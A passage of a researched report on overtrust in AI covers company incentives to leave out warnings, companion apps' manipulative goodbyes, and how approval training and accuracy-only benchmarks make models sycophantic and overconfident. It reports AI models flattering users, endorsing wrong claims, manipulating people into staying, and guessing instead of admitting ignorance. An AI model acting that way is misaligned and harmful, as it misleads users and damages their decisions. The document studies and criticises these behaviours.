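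She also thinks it is a mistake to talk of rebuilding trust, because other people give trust and an institution can't rebuild it for them. The institution can only be trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable, and give people evidence of this that they can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which is better evidence than a promise. Applied to AI, her argument is a strong objection to the repair experiments, because the warehouse robot mostly offers words after an error.

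Other philosophers object to trusting machines at all. Bryson (2018) writes in *AI & Global Governance*, "No one should trust Artificial Intelligence". She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises, and people and software are not peers. Freiman describes the tradition behind this view, in which you can feel betrayed by a friend who lets you down but only disappointed by a shelf that collapses. On this account, we rely on machines and trust, or distrust, the people responsible for them. Bryson adds that we can hold those people to account, as we do carmakers when their vehicles crash, so we don't need to trust the AI itself.

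Metzinger, a member of the expert group, reached the same conclusion. The week the Commission presented the guidelines, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced as *Expert commentary*. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company with robust AI will behave unethically more effectively. He thought the phrase was really about "developing future markets". He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. A year later, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, called the emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable" in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

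Freiman reports several replies to this objection. Braun, Bleher and Hummel argue that the traditional account is too narrow, because people do trust things that aren't individual humans, such as a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. Lee and See's definition also allows for trust in a machine. The objection matters in practice when the word "trust" leads people to treat software as a responsible party, because the company behind it may then escape blame. But dropping the word wouldn't solve overreliance, because the parking clerk would still have to decide whether to accept the next recommendation.

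Much research on trust in AI takes its definition from a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations, by Mayer and colleagues, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, reports that some philosophers go further and regard being unable to monitor the other party as essential to trust. Neither definition includes checking, so a designer who aims only for trust has no reason to make checking easier.

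This is why Peters and Visser want distrust alongside trust. By distrust they mean wariness rather than hostility, like that of a manager who pursues a promising deal while watching for trouble. They cite experiments in which suspicious people were more creative and remembered more, and one in which people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation. These experiments weren't about AI, and Peters and Visser concede that much of the work treating trust and distrust as separate is based more on common sense than on data. Their proposal is a promising way to design studies, but it hasn't yet been tested as a remedy for overtrust.

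### The case for building trust

People who want to build trust rightly point out that a useful system does no good if nobody uses it. Two classic studies of automation support them. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators didn't use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, and Muir and Moray found in 1996 that people used the automated systems they trusted and left the others alone. If an AI system could shorten waits in emergency rooms, as Carney hopes, unwarranted suspicion among hospital staff would hurt patients, and research that reduced it would be worthwhile. With chatbots, though, Peters and Visser think overtrust is arguably the bigger problem, because the mistakes are so fluently worded.

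The two studies show that trust affects use, but not that more use would have been better in a given case. An operator who is more confident in her own skill than in the machine may be right to leave it switched off. To know whether she is, someone has to compare her performance with the machine's.

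## What does a company gain when users trust its AI too much?

The company that runs an AI system is often best placed to compare the system's answers with the right ones, but it may lose money by acting on what it finds, because it earns more when people use the system often, keep coming back and hand it larger tasks. People do all of this more readily when they trust the system. Warnings and extra checking steps get in the way, so some people will use it less. Users also tend to dislike cognitive forcing, such as having to give their own answer first. When a user acts on a wrong answer, much of the harm falls on the user or on someone else, such as a patient or a client, so most of the benefit of a warning goes to people other than the company.

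The company wants users to rely on its AI, and it earns about the same from a user who relies on a right answer as from one who relies on a wrong answer and never finds out. It can therefore gain from overtrust even if nobody there wants users to be wrong. The user in the earlier example accepted 15 wrong answers without noticing, so none of them gave that user a reason to leave.

### A million queries

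Suppose an AI assistant earns one cent on each of a million queries, or $10,000 in total. Adding warnings would prevent $10,000 of harm but cut use by 5%, so the company would have a $500 incentive to leave them out.

The company saves only the part of that harm it would otherwise have had to bear, through compensation, refunds or customers who leave. If it bears a share *s* of the harm, it gains from the warnings only when

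*s* × $10,000 > $500, or *s* > 5%.

In general, the threshold is the income lost divided by the harm prevented. It matches the 5% fall in use here only because the harm prevented happens to equal the assistant's total income. With other assumptions it moves a good deal:

| Assumption | Income lost | Harm prevented | Share of harm the company must bear before warning pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $500 | $10,000 | 5% |
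| Each query also costs 0.4 cents to answer, which the company saves | $300 | $10,000 | 3% |
| Warnings put off 20% of use | $2,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| A vague warning that most people ignore (1% of use lost) | $100 | $500 | 20% |
| Warnings only where errors are likely (1% of use lost) | $100 | $8,000 | 1.25% |

Suppose the company's only cost from errors is compensation. If one harmed user in 50 recovers the full loss, the company bears 2% of the harm, and in the original example it makes business sense to leave the warnings out. If one in ten recovers it, the company bears 10%, and it makes business sense to include them. The last row suggests that better engineering would also help, since a company that can tell where its system is likely to be wrong needs much less outside pressure for warnings to make business sense.

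The example leaves out what users lose when warnings deter them from making 50,000 queries, some of which would have been useful. If the value to users averaged five cents per query, they would lose $2,500 and the warnings would still clearly be worthwhile. At 25 cents, they would lose $12,500, which is more than the harm prevented, and the company would be right not to warn. So a company that leaves out a warning isn't necessarily putting profit ahead of its users.

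The weakest step in the argument is the claim that warnings reduce use by much. A company could test this by showing a warning to a random half of its users, and some companies probably have, but there is little published evidence on the size of the effect.

### What different companies charge for

How much a company gains from overtrust depends on how it charges.

When a company charges a flat monthly subscription, an extra query brings in no revenue and costs money to run. The ideal subscriber asks a few questions, is happy with the answers and renews. The company therefore has a reason to keep subscribers satisfied, but no direct reason to maximise the time they spend using the AI. Subscribers who don't notice errors are usually satisfied.

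A developer gains most directly from delegation under pay-per-use pricing, where its income rises with every task a customer hands over. This pricing is common when businesses build the developer's model into their own software. But these customers see a bill for each task and often have their own records to check the results against.

Advertisers usually pay per thousand views or per click, so an advertising-funded assistant earns more when people use it more. Trust may also raise the price of each advertisement, because a recommendation is worth more inside an answer that people believe. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that product mentions are less worrying than subtler kinds of influence. An assistant could frame a question in a sponsor's favour or gradually shift a user's preferences, and users can't discount an influence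 they don't notice. So far, the evidence for these methods is mostly scattered demonstrations that they are feasible.

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, often combine several sources of income. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of the most downloaded. Three (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) carried advertisements, and all except the wellness app Flourish sold premium add-ons. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) found that companion platforms were developing ways to make money from the conversation itself, such as limits on dialogue.

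*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues more generally that the interests of a commercial assistant's developer and its user will often diverge. The developer controls the assistant's training, persona and memory, and often optimises for engagement, meaning how much and how regularly people use the product. This is an argument about incentives, so other evidence is needed to show that users respond as it assumes.

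### Do people come back to a model that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) by studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One dataset was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

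They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a single reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. In these live chats, participants who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

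The participants also preferred the model that had misled them. Across the experiments, they rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic model's ability 8% more and its morality 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that worse advice can earn more trust, but the 13% is a poor basis for a revenue forecast because it reflects what people said straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they came back. The comparison is also quite extreme. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people disliking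 a model that condemned them. A company would more likely be choosing between flattery and tactful honesty, and the difference between those could be much smaller. The researchers acknowledge that they left out a neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In another experiment, the same researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. If this holds more widely, labelling an answer as AI-generated, which is an easy warning to add, could lose a company some goodwill without protecting anyone.

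Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives adoption and engagement. They inferred this from users' preferences and did not study developers.

### "Before you go"

De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four messages with the companion, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

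On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others that the companion would suffer, and others that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, which is run as a public benefit corporation, produced none in 200 replies. That is consistent with the idea that business models affect how manipulative the replies are, but Flourish is only one app, and the audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

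The researchers then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which they could leave or keep chatting. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The other manipulative replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. The researchers traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters the person had said again that they wanted to leave.

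In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and refused to let them go, and 70 when it begged them to stay. After the "one more thing" line it was 43, which is not a statistically significant difference from the neutral goodbye, even though people saw the line as more manipulative.

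These experiments don't measure overtrust, since someone who stays an extra minute to hear what Jessie has to say hasn't come to believe anything false. They do show that a company can raise an engagement figure without giving people anything they value, and that whether users punish it depends on how crude the method is. A company that tracks both engagement and cancellations would learn to drop the arm-grabbing but keep teasers like Jessie's. Unwarranted confidence in an answer is even harder for users to notice, so cancellations are even less likely to discourage companies from encouraging it.

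### What OpenAI measured

There is less evidence about decisions inside companies. The most detailed account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered.

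By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. That month the company released an update that test users liked and came back to, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too flattering. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

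OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it looked at whether they returned because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People do abandon tools that don't help them, and a return visit is a better sign of value than an extra minute of chat. But someone who received a wrong answer and believed it will also return, and OpenAI can't distinguish that person from a well-served user by counting visits. A company that cares about renewals therefore has an incentive to leave overtrust alone, even if it truthfully says that it doesn't optimise for time spent.

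The same account also contains evidence that OpenAI did not always put engagement first. In August 2025, the company replaced its default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Outside experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer. OpenAI also began encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions. Some users complained that the new model was cold, and by mid-October the company was letting people choose a friendlier personality, to win back some of the appeal to users it had given up for safety.

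The investigation is mostly about people in mental health crises, not about how often ordinary users accept wrong answers. It also relies partly on anonymous sources and describes one company in 2025. It shows that return rates mattered in at least one important decision, but not how much they matter across the industry.

### How overtrust becomes user error

How much of the harm from overtrust falls on a company depends on whether anyone traces the harm back to it, and there are often several firms between the model's developer and the user who believed its output.

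In a hypothetical case, an employer buys an AI human resources assistant from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. An employee asks how much notice she must give before parental leave. The assistant confidently gives the wrong figure, and she misses the deadline. In its terms, the model developer tells software firms to test the model for their own purposes. In its contract, the software firm tells the employer to check the assistant against the employer's own policies. On its intranet, the employer tells staff to verify important answers. The employee didn't, so the incident is reported as her failure to verify the answer.

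The report is accurate but leaves out that the assistant had been right for months, gave no sign of doubt, and had 30 other users at the company who accepted the same figure. One person's failure to check may be carelessness, but the employer could have learned something about the product from 31 such failures if anyone had added up the cases. Each organisation has only some of the facts. The developer knows roughly how often its model makes things up, while the employer knows its leave policy and what happened to the employee.

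The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this kind of situation as a market failure. Private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the price of a product then doesn't reflect its full cost to society. Harm from overtrust often has all three of these traits. The report adds that responsibility for AI is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that outsiders lack full information about how companies manage risk. Both make it harder to connect a harm to a particular design choice.

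Experts mostly don't think users should carry the responsibility for AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. For nearly all of 24 risks, the experts rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, the economic term for when those who can reduce a risk don't suffer the harm it causes.

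The experts agreed less about developers and deployers. One put primary responsibility on developers because they choose a model's design and default settings. Another, writing about AI's effect on public information, blamed deployers because they choose the defaults and safeguards that users encounter and also "capture engagement gains". A third pointed out that companies such as OpenAI and Google both develop and deploy AI. This matters for consumer chatbots because there is no software firm or employer between the company and the user, so the user is the only other party to blame.

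Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th in severity. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about. The scale's highest level was more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it would be easy to underrate millions of small mistakes that nobody adds up.

Expert opinion doesn't seem to change what companies say in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. However, a company may manage a risk without writing about it, and the sample leaves out privately owned AI developers.

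A company's own staff sometimes predict that users will trust its AI too much, which makes it hard to call that trust user error. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested the company's technology in 2020 after learning that vulnerable people were relying on chatbot companions built with it.

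### What pushes the other way

Companies also have reasons to reduce overtrust. In the example above, each of these reasons makes the company bear a larger share of the harm.

Lawsuits give a company the most direct reason to reduce overtrust. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, and Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* reports that most legal experts don't expect chatbots to have the legal protection that social media platforms have. But a company worried about lawsuits may choose the warning that looks best in court rather than the one that changes what users do. A permanent line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes puts off almost no users, and the company can cite it later in its defense.

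Business customers may be a stronger influence. An insurer that pays out on a wrong answer bears the loss itself, can check a sample of answers against its own files, and can take its contract elsewhere. However, the manager who bought the system may have promised that most of the staff would use it, and would then notice low use sooner than wrong answers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies feel pressure to adopt AI to satisfy shareholders and keep up with competitors, but have no equal incentive to make sure it is trustworthy.

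Investors could reward caution as well. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. But only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good, which suggests that many would struggle to identify those companies.

Concern for its reputation can also push a company to correct its AI. Users mocked OpenAI's flattering April update, and the company withdrew it within days. But it went back to its March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic, and for some people ChatGPT remained too agreeable through the spring and summer. This pressure also depends on users noticing what is wrong, so it should work best where errors soon come to light. A programmer finds out within minutes that the code doesn't run, but someone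 who takes bad advice about a quarrel with a sister may never find out that it was bad, and may even recommend the chatbot to a friend.

There is fairly strong evidence that users reward agreeable systems, and OpenAI's history shows that this can influence a company's decision to release a model. It is much less clear how much money a company would lose by warning users effectively. If it would lose very little, habit or technical difficulty explains the neglect better than profit does.

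A company could settle much of this by showing targeted warnings to a random group of users and comparing them with users who saw none. It would record how many wrong answers each group accepted, how many right answers they rejected, and whether they were still customers six months later. If the warned users made better decisions and stayed just as long, the commercial argument against warnings would be wrong for that product. If they made better decisions but more of them left, whether the company kept the warnings would show if it put users' decisions ahead of retention.

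Outsiders could test this argument by comparing products. If money matters as much as the argument assumes, answers from the same model should be hedged more often in a tool sold to insurers than in a free app funded by advertising, for equally hard questions. And if companies start to bear more of the harm, for instance after a costly court ruling, they should begin to warn users about the particular answers that are likely to be wrong. If they only lengthen their disclaimers, they have found a cheaper way to limit their share of the harm.

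## How does training on approval make models seem more reliable than they are?

A model can encourage overtrust even if nobody at the company wants it to. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and people judge an answer by what they notice in it. They notice a confident tone or agreement with them immediately, but they may need half an hour to find an error. If they approve of confident or agreeable answers slightly more often than they should, training can make a model sound surer than its accuracy justifies.

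### How raters' choices reach the model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. At this stage it can continue a document but isn't yet an assistant. To turn such a model into ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI first trains it to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, and it adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

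Many of these ratings come indirectly from people. A developer asks raters to compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can score huge numbers of responses that no person has read, but it also learns the raters' mistakes.

Suppose a rater has two minutes to compare two answers about whether a tenant can withhold rent. One is short, plain and wrong, while the other is right but adds that the rule depends on where the tenant lives. The rater can't check the law in that time and picks the first answer because it is clearer. If raters often choose this way, the reward model learns to give qualified answers lower scores, even on other subjects where a rater would have spotted the error. The language model then learns to leave qualifications out.

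Users can make the same mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that assertive phrasing, citations and a tidy structure make a chatbot look like an expert, so people assume a polished answer is reliable.

### Do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. When the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was affected most.

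The team tested whether raters had encouraged this by analyzing 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human choices that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature contributed to the rater's choice. The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature raised a response's chance of being chosen by much, at most from 50% to about 56%.

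Reinforcement learning keeps pushing a model towards whatever scores best, so even a small bias in the ratings could grow. Sharma and colleagues found only partial support for this. When they used the reward model that helped train Claude 2 to select responses increasingly strictly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also had the same reward model score responses within a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Selecting responses by these scores produced more truthful answers than selecting by the ordinary ones, so the reward model had already learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

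One difficulty with the early work is that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where a response endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. They examined three datasets of human choices, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The last column of the table covers cases where the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

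| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Difference (points) | Difference for invalid moral or personal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

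Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to provide it. Ratings seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are being asked. Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it.

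However, even sensible choices could train a reward model to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right. This could happen if most users in a dataset are right, because the better responses would then usually be the ones that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the datasets to test it.

They ran a training experiment with AI judges, which developers also use in place of human raters. They asked Claude Opus to write marking instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request never mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge with either these instructions or opposite ones. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement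 averaged 39.9% with the original instructions, 36.9% with the opposite ones and 37.9% with a neutral judge.

The researchers picked these 20 qualities because they were likely to cause trouble, and another 20 chosen at random had effects in both directions. The three-point gap therefore doesn't show how large the problem is in commercial models. But instructions that sound kind produced the gap without anyone asking for flattery.

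### The cost of a hedge

People are more likely to trust an answer that agrees with what they already think. Confident wording can increase their trust in any answer, and the evidence that reward models contribute to the problem is stronger for confident wording than for agreement.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues compared a reward model's scores for plain statements, statements strengthened by words such as "certainly", and statements weakened by words such as "perhaps". Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. The researchers had expected human raters to prefer emphatic certainty, but found that raters had no such preference and disliked hedging.

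A model can state a guess as plainly as a fact, so plain wording is a poor guide to reliability. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, while models without that training did the opposite.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model in its tests preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. This is bad for users because a hedge on a wrong answer may be the only sign that they should check it. The reward models were also worse at recognising correct answers that contained a hedge, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average. A correction method reduced the bias in all the models, and its effect depended partly on how uncertain the model really was. That is better than simply rewarding hedges, which would teach a model to hedge every answer.

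Reinforcement learning can also make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers less accurate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

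### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame how developers test models as well as how they train them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining.

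The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The tester picks a threshold *t*, the confidence below which a model shouldn't answer, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

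| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Threshold 0.5 (error costs 1) | Threshold 0.75 (error costs 3) | Threshold 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can hold back unless guessing is harmless.

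The same team published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first. Adding one point for each correct answer and subtracting one point for each error would give o4-mini −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so it had lost the first comparison only because it declined to guess.

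"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could earn a 3 or 4, while an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts could earn a 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that benchmarks don't directly cause models to make false statements. They influence models indirectly, because developers choose the data, methods and models that score well. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't train a model for each scoring rule and compare the results. They also identify an earlier cause that better scoring wouldn't remove. Some facts appear only once in the training text, and a model trained only to predict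 words tends to make up facts of that kind.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong in a product. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

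Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing a small number of users on the new model with users on the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The New York Times, however, reported that the team responsible for tone did find the model too flattering.

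Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it. It now describes this decision as "the wrong call".

The model had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which was also among the measures in the A/B test. A test like this can't reveal that users approve of the wrong things, because it counts their approval as success. The user in the earlier example might well have given all 15 wrong answers a thumbs-up. Training on those ratings would make such answers more common, and an A/B test would then show that users were happier.

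By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May it promised changes to how it reviews models:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.
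- Sycophancy tests become part of the review. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time but had no such test in place.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and OpenAI improves both its standard tests and its A/B tests.
- Announcements of updates, including small ones, explain the model's known limitations.

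The account is unusually frank, but OpenAI wrote it within a week of the rollback and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up signal may have mattered less than its prominence in the account suggests.

### How newer models do

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite sycophancy. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Several Claude models had rates close to zero.

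Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by seven points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Many assistants now store information about their users, which makes them more helpful but may also make them more agreeable.

The models also agreed most often when the message signalled that the user didn't want disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% when it signalled openness. They may therefore be least likely to challenge the people who most need a second opinion.

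The lowest rates of inappropriate agreement are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. The AI grader matched human labels about 92% of the time, so small differences between the best models mean little. The test also doesn't penalize challenging a valid claim, so a model that disputed everything would get a perfect score despite being of little use.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the calibration of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA questions that stated how much credit "I don't know" would earn. The models abstained more often as the credit rose, but not nearly often enough. When the credit was equivalent to a three-point or nine-point penalty for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

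The team also tried a simple remedy, having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

Developers have released newer models since both tests, so these figures are better evidence of how much models vary than of how the latest ones behave.

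### Neglect or a technical fault?

The gap between 0.18% and 47.88% suggests that training on approval doesn't inevitably cause sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also provide direct evidence that further training reduces it. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, work on ten faults in small open models. Two of the faults, giving in to a user's stated belief and answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance, are closely related to overtrust.

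Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and tested it on several public benchmarks. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the agents didn't need a better model to provide them.

For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had suggested methods for seven of the faults. This comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

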